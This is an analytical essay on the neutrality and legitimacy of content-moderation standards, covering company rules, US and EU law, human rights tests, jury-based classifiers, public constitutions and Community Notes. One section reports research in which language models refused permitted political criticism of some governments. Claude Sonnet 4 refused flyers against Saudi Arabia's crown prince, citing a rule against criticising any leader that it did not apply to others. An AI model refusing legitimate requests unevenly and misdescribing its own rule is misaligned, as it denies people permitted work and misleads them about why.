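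Still, a visible policy has an advantage over a hidden one. In their audit of reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang could steer only systems that had the policy in the prompt. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, classifies requests as harmful or not without naming the category of harm, so a user who disagrees can't tell which rule to challenge.

### The same words under a new rule

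On 7 January 2025, Meta relaxed its hate speech rules and renamed them rules on "hateful conduct". The new rules allow users to call people mentally ill because they are gay or transgender, which the old rules prohibited. Meta's reason was that such claims are part of political and religious debate. A post that called gay people mentally ill therefore broke the rules on 6 January but not on 8 January, though gay readers presumably found it no less hurtful. A model that applied the rules perfectly would have removed the post on the first date and left it up on the second, and it would have been correct both times.

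*Case as Judge* (2026) tests this kind of change on a larger scale. It presents a moderation system that relies on a library of past decisions, which an operator can edit when the policy changes. Its test set has 50,000 posts, including 10,000 whose correct label changed with the policy.

People can reasonably disagree about whether Meta's rules became more neutral. A supporter of the change could say that the old rules took a side in an ongoing debate and that Meta no longer does. A critic could point out that Meta still prohibits calling people mentally ill because of their race or religion, so it has made an exception for one insult against particular groups. They measure neutrality from different baselines, so enforcing the rules more consistently would not settle the disagreement.

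The way Meta made the change also drew criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’* reports that the Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews Meta's decisions, criticized Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and publishing nothing about whether it had first assessed their effect on human rights. Meta's new rules were at least public, whereas Jigsaw did not announce what had become more acceptable when it retrained Perspective and thousands of verdicts changed.

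### American laws on viewpoint and ideology

A government can claim more authority than a company, because voters can remove it. But governments have strong reasons to favour some opinions about themselves. In China, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), AI companies must ensure that generated content reflects "core socialist values". A model that perfectly follows this rule, set by a recognised authority, is still not politically neutral.

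Some American politicians have instead tried to require neutrality by law. HB 20, which Texas enacted in 2021, applies to social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. It forbids them to "censor" users or posts because of their viewpoint. Censoring includes demoting a post as well as removing it. Platforms may still remove unlawful content, incitement to crime and specific threats of violence that target people for characteristics such as race or religion. The law regulates what the platform does, so it would cover decisions by classifiers and language models as well as by people. It would not cover A and B on a newspaper's site, because it excludes sites that mainly publish their own material and where comments are incidental.

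HB 20 requires same treatment in a strict form. Facebook could presumably apply a rule against swearing. But if it removed the courteous comment that women are less fit to govern, it would have to treat the opposite viewpoint the same way and remove comments that women are just as fit. A platform would therefore have to either publish contempt for a group or remove all comments on the subject. Supporters of the law accept this because they think the largest platforms resemble telephone companies, which have to carry everyone's calls. Critics reply that a platform selects and ranks posts, which a telephone company doesn't do.

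In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court largely sided with the critics. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion treated a platform that compiles a feed according to its own content standards as a speaker, somewhat like a newspaper editor. She wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". But instead of striking down HB 20, the Court set aside the lower courts' rulings on the Texas law and a similar one from Florida, and sent both cases back because those courts had not considered everything the laws might apply to. Under the majority's reasoning, the viewpoint rule would be very hard to enforce against a feed like Facebook's, but the Court did not decide whether the law could be applied in other ways.

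In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked what would happen if a platform's owners simply told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and relied on a language model to determine what that meant. It might be unclear whether any human had made the kind of choice that the First Amendment protects. If she is right to worry, a company that writes a detailed policy and uses a model to apply it has a better claim to constitutional protection than one that leaves the meaning of "hateful" to the model.

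The federal government has used its power as a customer instead. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to the summary in *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* (Hall, 2026), truth-seeking gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, while ideological neutrality means that models should be nonpartisan tools that don't encode ideological judgements. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which told agencies how to carry out the order and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

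These requirements bind federal agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell to them. They don't cover moderation on Facebook or a newspaper's site, but they would apply if an agency bought a language model to judge speech, for example to screen public comments on a proposed regulation. They presumably wouldn't cover a conventional classifier that only returns scores, because the order concerns models that generate language.

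The order mainly requires developers to aim for neutrality. They must not *intentionally* build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asked for those judgements or can easily see them. The order might therefore permit a biased screening policy that an agency wrote itself, since the bias would come from the user.

Critics object that the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, so it demands neutrality while naming one side's beliefs as the bias. The text isn't limited to that example and would equally forbid a developer to build in conservative dogma. But officials decide which models to investigate, and a vendor who has read the order knows which complaints to expect. Hall, a political economist at Stanford, considers the guidance a reasonable start but doesn't want the government to rule on particular answers. He would leave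 this to independent evaluators, and he advises Forum AI, a company building such an evaluation service.

A newer proposal could affect more companies. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on a policy statement about AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert finds the premise speculative. If the Commission adopts the statement, it could matter whether a model is asked for a forecast or a verdict. A developer who deliberately skewed the answer to "What share of abortion opponents would call comment B toxic?" might be at risk, because that question is factual, whereas "Is comment B hateful?" is at least partly a question about values.

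### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, does not require platforms to be neutral between viewpoints. Article 14 requires providers of online services to explain in their terms how they restrict users' content, including any use of algorithmic decision-making. Article 14(4) requires them to enforce those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard for everyone's rights and legitimate interests, including users' freedom of expression.

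Article 14 applies more directly to systems that judge speech than either American measure does, because such systems help enforce the restrictions. It also covers far more companies than HB 20, since it has no threshold of 50 million users. A site that used the same Perspective score cutoff for German and English comments, and therefore removed far more of the German ones, would struggle to show that its enforcement was objective.

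Article 14(4) requires the same treatment in enforcement, but how far it limits the rules themselves is less clear. A religious site can diligently and objectively apply a rule that allows comment A and prohibits comment B, and regulators would have to decide whether due regard for users' rights requires anything more. Critics can object that words like "objective" and "proportionate" leave too much to officials and judges. Defenders can reply that a more precise law would have the government writing the rules on speech, and that the Act gives users other protections. Platforms generally have to tell users why they removed a post, and all but small platforms have to offer a complaint process that doesn't rely on automated decisions alone.

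### The tests in human rights law

Human rights law has the widest claim to authority, because more than 170 states have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 19 protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A state may restrict this freedom only if the restriction is set out in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate.

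The Covenant binds states, not companies. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) explains that under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, all companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. The Board uses this responsibility, which is not a legal duty, to hold Meta to the Covenant's tests, and it treats Meta's rules roughly as a court would treat a law.

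A newspaper could apply the tests to comment A. Legality requires a rule that people can find and understand before they post, and that limits moderators' discretion. "No toxic comments" would probably fail, especially if the site never published its threshold. "Don't accuse people of serious crimes because of how they vote" would be much more likely to pass.

The rule must also serve one of the aims the Covenant lists: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. These aims include protecting a woman from harassment after an abortion but not keeping advertisers happy.

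A restriction is necessary only if it works and nothing milder would work as well. If a warning or a lower place on the page would prevent the harm, the site shouldn't remove the comment. Finally, a restriction is proportionate only if the harm it prevents justifies the burden on the author. The Board gives political speech "particularly high" protection, even when it is sharp, so both A and B would probably stay up. The result might be different if someone sent comment B to the same campaigner every morning.

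These tests come closest to a neutral justification, because a site can usually apply them without deciding who is right about abortion. They aren't value-free, since they openly treat free expression as important and rank political speech above some other kinds. The phrase "the rights of others" can also reopen the dispute, because an abortion opponent may want it to include the unborn, and the tests don't specify whether it does. But people on both sides have an interest in a rule that protects their own political speech, and most companies' rules can't offer them that.

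### How the Oversight Board applies them

Meta created the Oversight Board and also funds it (Constantin, 2026, *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*). The Board has 20 members from different countries and political backgrounds. Meta has agreed to be bound by its decisions on individual posts. Meta must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. It had responded to 326 by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board gives examples of its influence, such as the restoration of Iranian posts that said "down with Khamenei".

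A common objection is that the tests are too vague to determine an answer, so the Board's members apply their own values. The Oversight Board's September 2026 decision *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* lends this some support. It concerns a fake video in which a Scottish councillor appears to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women". Meta left the video up, reasoning that it accused only some refugees. A majority of the Board found it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes, and ordered Meta to remove it as hateful conduct. A minority thought the video attacked the politician's supposed views, not refugees, and that its political nature called for a higher threshold for removal.

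They all read the same rule and disagreed mainly about what the video meant. No set of tests could have removed that disagreement. The Board can reply that it publishes its reasons and dissents, so anyone can see where the judgement was made. In this case, two people had reported the video and appealed, and no human at Meta looked at it until the Board took up the case. A user whose case reaches the Board therefore receives much better treatment than almost everyone else, and software will decide most of the remaining cases.

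In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (March 2026), the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed Meta's plan to moderate with more advanced AI but worried about language models deciding what people may say "without human rights considerations necessarily at their core". They asked for regular audits and the publication of test results. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026) announces research by the Board that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. Meta has given the Board early, confidential access to its new system. The Board also asked the public how such systems should send cases to human reviewers, handle appeals and undergo audits.

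In one of the replies, CyberWell, a non-profit that campaigns against antisemitism online, described an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The caption used a juice box emoji as code for Jews. The legality test demands clear rules, and a precise rule against praising the Holocaust covers this video. But a model that doesn't know the code may still misunderstand the post and miss the violation.

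### The Board's test of political speech

The Board's July 2026 study tested whether language models reproduce the speech laws of repressive governments. Researchers gave ten models from six companies seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places. The authorities actively enforce laws against criticising them in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, but not in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain or the United States. The researchers repeated each request five times, in English from Australia, and collected 13,524 answers.

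The requests included one for a protest flyer and one for a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. The Oversight Board used a version of CoPE to sort the answers into refusals and compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time. Policy-reading models can evidently be very accurate when people mostly agree on what the categories mean.

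The models behind this average differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of the requests about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones, while Grok 4 Fast refused none. The pattern also didn't hold for every kind of request. Models refused to give a yes-or-no opinion on a government equally often for both groups of countries, and they refused almost all requests to justify or satirise violence.

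The flyer requests worked like a swap test, since only the target changed. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, and in one answer said that it couldn't criticise him "or any other specific political leader". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable. An author who received such an explanation from a moderation system might wrongly believe that the system had an even-handed rule.

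The study can't show why the models behaved this way. The cause might be their training text, a general caution about putting people in danger, or a deliberate restriction. Taiwan's results suggest that local law alone doesn't explain the refusals. Its authorities don't punish such criticism, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with an average of 7.5% for the other permissive places. With only five places in each group, one unusual case can greatly affect the averages.

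The models were writing political speech rather than judging it, so a model that won't write a flyer against the Thai king might still moderate one fairly. But companies build moderation tools on general models like these, and a site whose written policy protects criticism of every government could end up moderating criticism of some governments more strictly than others. The Board recommends that AI companies tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced an answer, and name the country concerned. A moderation system could tell users the same when it removes their comments, so that they know whether to complain to the site, the model's developer or a government.

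## Standards drawn from users and the public

A newspaper could also ask the people who read and write its comments to set the standard. They have to live with the results, which arguably gives them a better claim than a company or a government has. But they disagree about comments A and B, so the newspaper still needs a way to settle on one standard.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that AI developers shouldn't try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even if they found it, they couldn't convince everyone by evidence and argument, because reasonable people hold different values, so they would be imposing their values on people who reject them. Gabriel thinks developers should instead look for principles that people with different values can accept as fair, and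 in this sense he calls the problem "political not metaphysical".

He considers three ways to find such principles. Developers could look for principles that people already share, perhaps for different reasons, such as human rights. They could ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who didn't know whether they had written A or B would be unlikely to choose a rule that deletes only A. But they might choose to delete both comments or to publish both, depending on whether they feared insults or censorship more.

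The remaining way is to combine people's actual views, which is difficult. Suppose a third of a site's readers would most like it to remove both comments, then to add a warning label, then to publish them unlabelled. Another third prefer a label, then unlabelled publication, then removal. The last third prefer unlabelled publication, then removal, then a label, because they find labels patronising. Two-thirds of readers then prefer removal to a label, two-thirds prefer a label to unlabelled publication, and two-thirds prefer unlabelled publication to removal. Whichever option the site picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

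Gabriel acknowledges such paradoxes but still sees value in voting and public discussion, because they can give a decision legitimacy, meaning that the people bound by it accept that whoever made it had the right to decide. Even when a good argument shows that a rule is justified, a vote can also show that people have endorsed it.

### Juries that the operator chooses

The people who rate a classifier's training comments influence what it flags, but often nobody has chosen them with that in mind. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator choose whose judgements count and in what proportion. The operator specifies who should fill twelve seats, for example six women and six men. The software has learned from past ratings how each rater in its data tends to judge comments. It draws twelve raters who fit the seats, predicts how toxic each would find a new comment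 on a scale from 0 to 4, and averages the predictions. It repeats this for 100 juries with the same composition and takes the median result, so that one unusual jury can't determine the outcome.

The software's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that gives one answer for everybody. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individual raters.

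Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit communities to compose juries for an imaginary platform. In the 16 usable answers, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters, which was 74% white. The shares of liberals and conservatives were nearly the same as in the pool. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's verdicts, mostly for comments on which raters disagreed.

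That figure doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. It also combines the effects of changing the mix of raters and changing the program, because the researchers didn't run the new program with the original mix. Some verdicts may have changed only because the new program predicts ratings more accurately.

The obvious objection is that an operator can determine the verdict by choosing the jury. Under the earlier invented figures for comments A and B, an evenly split jury would flag neither. But the operator could get A flagged by replacing two conservatives with progressives. The jury would then have eight progressives and four conservatives, and the expected share of votes to flag would be 53% for A and 37% for B.

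Gordon and colleagues accept that an operator who selects racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They also worry that companies will blame the jury for decisions they should defend themselves. They reply that an ordinary classifier has a jury too, though nobody chose it deliberately and outsiders usually can't inspect it. They want operators to publish the composition of their juries and let the people affected challenge it. They also suggest a public version of the tool, so that anyone can see how another jury would have decided.

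This would improve on Perspective, whose raters are still unknown. But A's author could still ask who gave the site the right to choose the jurors. In an American court, no single person picks the jury, and the jurors hear the case and discuss it. Here the site picks the jury, and the jurors are predictions about people who rated other comments, with no discussion among them.

### Principles drafted by the public

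A developer can also ask the public to write the rules. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible responses. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment in which about 1,000 American adults supplied the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

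The 1,002 participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement a score for group-aware consensus:

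score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees.

If 80% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.64. If everyone in one group and 60% of the other agree, it scores only 0.60, although the average is still 80%. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was about 0.72, equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group. The researchers set this cut-off by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.

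About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. A model trained on the public's constitution did about as well at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

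*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly addresses this by keeping out statements that either of the two groups mostly rejects, but it protects only the groups that the software finds. If 3% of each group objected to a statement and everyone else agreed, the statement would still score 0.94.

The researchers also had considerable influence over the result. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, decided which submissions were irrelevant, and reworded the winning statements as instructions. They made many of these choices openly and tried to change the wording as little as possible, but someone else might have produced a different constitution from the same votes.

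Principles with broad support tend to be general, which is the larger difficulty for a comment section. Nearly everyone can agree that a moderator should be respectful and unbiased and still disagree about comment A. Huang and colleagues included each principle separately and left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

A developer could instead ask people to judge specific cases. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to at least five prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the company's own written rules for its chatbots. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, but less often on material near the limits of acceptable speech, such as political and sexual content. The overall agreement may therefore be little help to a moderator, who mostly handles material near those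 limits.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes that these answers suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and it acknowledges that a highly automated process may not be legitimate enough. OpenAI can argue that 1,000 people ranking isolated answers had no reason to consider wider risks, such as mass political manipulation. That is a good reason not to adopt every result automatically, but because OpenAI keeps the final decision, participants can't know in advance whether it will act on their answers.

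### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, gives its users more power. Contributors write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. Contributors tend to approve of notes by their political allies and reject those by their opponents, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). The larger side would usually win a simple vote, so X publishes a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

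Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, explain how the software does this. Each rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The software predicts the rating that rater u will give note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general level of ratings across the whole system, i_u is the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who calls most notes helpful, and i_n is the note's own quality. The last term measures the match between viewpoints. The software places every rater and note on a number line. If the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions is positive and raises the prediction. If they are on opposite sides, the product is negative and lowers it. The software calculates the positions from who has agreed with whom, without labels for who is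 left-wing or right-wing.

The following invented figures show two notes, with raters of average leniency at +1 and −1 on the line.

| | Partisan note | Shared note |
|---|---|---|
| General level and leniency (μ + i_u) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Quality of the note (i_n) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Position of the note (f_n) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Predicted rating from the left | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Predicted rating from the right | 0 | 0.8 |

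If nine in ten raters are on the left, the partisan note averages 0.9 and the shared note only 0.8. But X requires a quality of at least 0.40, so it publishes only the shared note. Adding more left-wing raters would raise the partisan note's average without showing that it appeals to anyone else. The software also penalises large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of f_n, so it attributes a note's ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to quality.

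Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested this approach in surveys. People who saw notes chosen by this kind of formula were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a large majority of contributors. Respondents from both parties also found the formula's choices more helpful than those of simpler methods, Democrats by about 3 percentage points and Republicans by about 10. In a later survey, however, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the chosen notes helpful.

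*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) describes the aim of this method as neutrality between viewpoints and says that it shifts discretion from platforms to users. X likewise says that the notes don't represent its viewpoint. These claims are fair if neutrality means same treatment, because the formula contains no opinion about abortion or any other subject. But its designers decided that agreement between opponents matters more than the number of supporters, and that one line is enough to describe political disagreement.

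Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, think one line is too few to describe how raters disagree. They refitted the basic model to 213 million ratings and found a second division, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Still, if two conservatives disagree about whether to trust public health agencies, a note that persuades both has bridged a real division that the formula can't represent.

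The method also leaves most notes unpublished. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, reports that X publishes about 9% of them, on average 26 hours after the original post. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that many accurate notes on politically sensitive subjects are never published, and that some are published but later disappear.

Disagreement isn't the only reason. Because of the penalty on quality, every note in effect starts with about nine imaginary ratings that give it no credit. If real raters like a note by an average of 0.5 more than their leniency and viewpoints would predict, its quality after k ratings is about

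0.5 × k / (k + 9),

so it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte examined notes that had failed only this requirement and found that about a third would pass if further ratings resembled the existing ones. X could publish many of these sooner without giving up approval across political lines, though it would then depend more on the first few raters.

### Maximum equal approval

Community Notes adds information to posts but doesn't remove them. Meta, which has copied the system in the United States, says in its *Community Notes PAO* that notes are separate from content moderation. A site would have to adapt cross-group approval to use it for removing comments.

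Stray (2025) suggests in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a chatbot should answer a controversial question in the way that achieves "maximum equal approval". Researchers would show possible answers to people on each side and ask whether each answer fairly represents their view, among others. If one answer satisfies 80% of one side and 30% of the other, a second satisfies 45% of each, and a third satisfies 25% of each, the chatbot should give the second. The highest equal approval may still be low, and Stray guesses that it might be only 20% on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide.

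A chatbot can try many wordings, but a moderator must judge a comment as written. The closest equivalent is probably to ask people on each side whether they object, and flag the comment only if most people on every side do. The comment's score is then the lowest share of objectors on any side. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes a similar measure that ranks statements by their lowest approval in any group.

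With invented figures, the rule gives these results:

| Comment | Progressives who object | Conservatives who object | Lowest share | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 20% | No |
| B | 20% | 70% | 20% | No |
| "Shut up, you moron" | 90% | 85% | 85% | Yes |

Comments A and B both stay up. It no longer matters whether two-thirds of the raters are Democrats, as long as the site measures each side separately and asks enough people on both. A majority also can't silence a minority side by outnumbering it. A site could use a language model to estimate each side's reaction, although models can misjudge both parties. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a similar method to select political posts that both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable.

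But the rule favors publishing. The site could instead publish a comment only if most of each side finds it *acceptable*. It would then delete both A and B, because only 30% of progressives accept A and only 30% of conservatives accept B. Both rules treat the two sides alike, so equal treatment gives no reason to choose between them. A site that values free expression will probably prefer the rule that publishes A and B, and should give that as its reason.

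Partisans could also abuse the rule. If conservatives refused to object to any insult aimed at progressives, no such insult would be flagged, and progressives could do the same. Not telling people that their answers affect removal might help for a while, but probably not once they learned how the site worked.

The most serious harm falls on groups too small to form a side. Suppose somebody posts, "Hide the silver, a Roma family has moved in." Roma make up 2% of the site's progressives and 2% of its conservatives. In each camp, 95% of them object, as do 30% of other progressives and 15% of other conservatives. Overall, about 31% of progressives and 17% of conservatives object, and the comment stays up. Even if every Roma reader objected, each share would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

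Counting Roma readers as a third side would not help them, because the site would still need most progressives and most conservatives to object before removing a comment. Each additional side makes removal harder. If the site instead required every side to accept a comment, recognising Roma readers would protect them, but any recognised group could block criticism of itself.

Stray writes that equal approval favours minorities because it puts every group on an equal footing. That is plausible for a chatbot's answer, which can include another perspective, but not for a decision to remove a comment. Stray also thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that methods based on agreement between opposing groups typically lack theoretical guarantees, such as guarantees for minorities. The Oversight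 Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) warns that majority groups may agree on a misleading or harmful note about a minority.

A defender of the rule might reply that a site could apply it only to disputes between large political camps and keep a separate rule against hate speech. Stray sees nothing wrong with building moral commitments into AI. But slurs and ethnic insults are a large part of what moderators deal with, so the separate rule would hardly be an exception.

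### Filters and labels that readers choose

A site could avoid most of these arguments by letting each reader decide what to see. Some sites already offer the simplest tool for this, a filter that lets readers set their own toxicity threshold. The filter still uses the same scores for every reader, so if it rates comment B too harshly, it does so for everyone.

The social network Bluesky goes further by letting people choose who does the judging. Anyone can run a labelling service, which attaches labels such as "rude" or "spoiler" to posts or accounts. Users subscribe to the services they trust and decide whether to hide posts with a given label, see a warning first, or see them as usual. A church group could label comment B as offensive and a women's group could label comment A, and neither would affect what the other group's subscribers see. Each service still has to choose raters, concepts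 and thresholds, but subscribers who dislike its choices can unsubscribe.

Letting users choose the standard comes closest to giving people one they have consented to, and it doesn't require the two sides to agree on anything. But many people never change a setting, so the default still matters. OpenAI says the same about its chatbots, which is one reason it consulted the public even though users can customise them. Stray adds that a system with many users will face countless disputes its designers didn't foresee, and that it needs a reasonable answer for people who haven't chosen a side.

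Some people may also want a common standard. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a survey in which Americans judged chatbots' answers to political questions. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks to answers that raters considered unslanted than to answers that leaned towards their own party. This suggests that offering each party its own version isn't the only way to please both, though the survey was about chatbots and doesn't show that people want the same moderation as their opponents.

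A platform still has to make some decisions for all its users. It has to remove some illegal material whether or not they want to see it, choose the default settings, and decide which labelling services to recommend. In Bluesky's own app, users can't unsubscribe from the company's moderation service, and the company removes some posts and accounts entirely. A newspaper also has to decide what to publish, because it may be legally or morally responsible for that material even if every reader has a filter.

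A filter can prevent a reader's distress, but it does nothing about harm that reaches her through other people. Suppose someone posts the home address of a doctor who performs abortions and calls her a murderer. She can hide the post from herself, but that doesn't stop anyone from going to her house, and she may not find out about the threat in time. A Roma reader can likewise hide the joke about silverware, but the neighbours and the landlord can still read it.

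Authors can't choose which services label them. If a popular service labels an author as abusive, thousands of subscribers may stop seeing anything that person writes. This isn't censorship in the usual sense, because subscribers are entitled to ignore whomever they like. But the author may have no way to appeal, and a service with enough subscribers has much the same power as a platform's own moderators.

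The best reply is to combine user choice with a short list of shared rules, like those against threats and publishing private addresses. Most people would accept those two, but the difficulty returns with further rules, such as ones against ethnic insults or calling voters murderers.

### Neutral rules and legitimate ones

Of these methods, cross-group approval is the most neutral between large political sides, because neither side can win by numbers alone. A jury's balance depends on who sits on it. Public drafting can produce an even-handed rule or a partisan one, depending on who takes part and how the organisers select the results. User choice lets each person have a one-sided standard. It is neutral mainly in that the platform favours none of these standards, except through its defaults and common rules.

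The order changes if the question is who has the right to decide. Readers have a strong reason to accept a filter they chose, but the doctor whose address is circulating has no reason to accept other people's filters. Public drafting has the best claim to bind everyone if the people affected can take part and the company commits to the result. Anthropic ran only an experiment and OpenAI only a consultation, so neither gave the public that authority. A jury chosen by the operator has a weak claim unless users have some say over who sits on it. Cross-group approval is likely to satisfy the sides whose approval it requires, but Roma readers could reasonably reject a rule under which their objections almost never matter. Community Notes also relies on volunteers, and Andreou and Sirivianos found that a small minority of them cast most of the ratings.

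Whether a standard is neutral therefore doesn't settle whether it is legitimate. If the members of a religious forum vote to allow comment A and ban comment B, their rule isn't neutral, but members who lost the vote may still accept it. If a company secretly adopts a rule that treats both comments alike, the rule is more neutral, but users may reasonably deny that the company had any right to impose it. A site that can't honestly call its standard neutral could still say that the people bound by it had a fair chance to shape it and can change it later.

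A fair vote can still produce a cruel standard. Gabriel points out that societies have accepted serious injustices in the past and may be doing so now, and warns against tying AI too closely to current moral beliefs. This is one reason to protect some rights from any vote, though people who disagree about those rights will also disagree about what a vote can decide.

There is also little evidence about whether people who lose under any of these methods accept the result. Hall argues that companies lack legitimacy when they grade their own models for bias, but that doesn't show which alternative would have it. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025), a research plan, proposes showing people chatbot answers with and without a description of the rule behind them, to see whether the description increases their trust. A site with a comment section could run a similar experiment by telling some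 people whose comments it removed how it arrived at its rule, telling others only that they broke it, and asking both groups whether they accept the decision.
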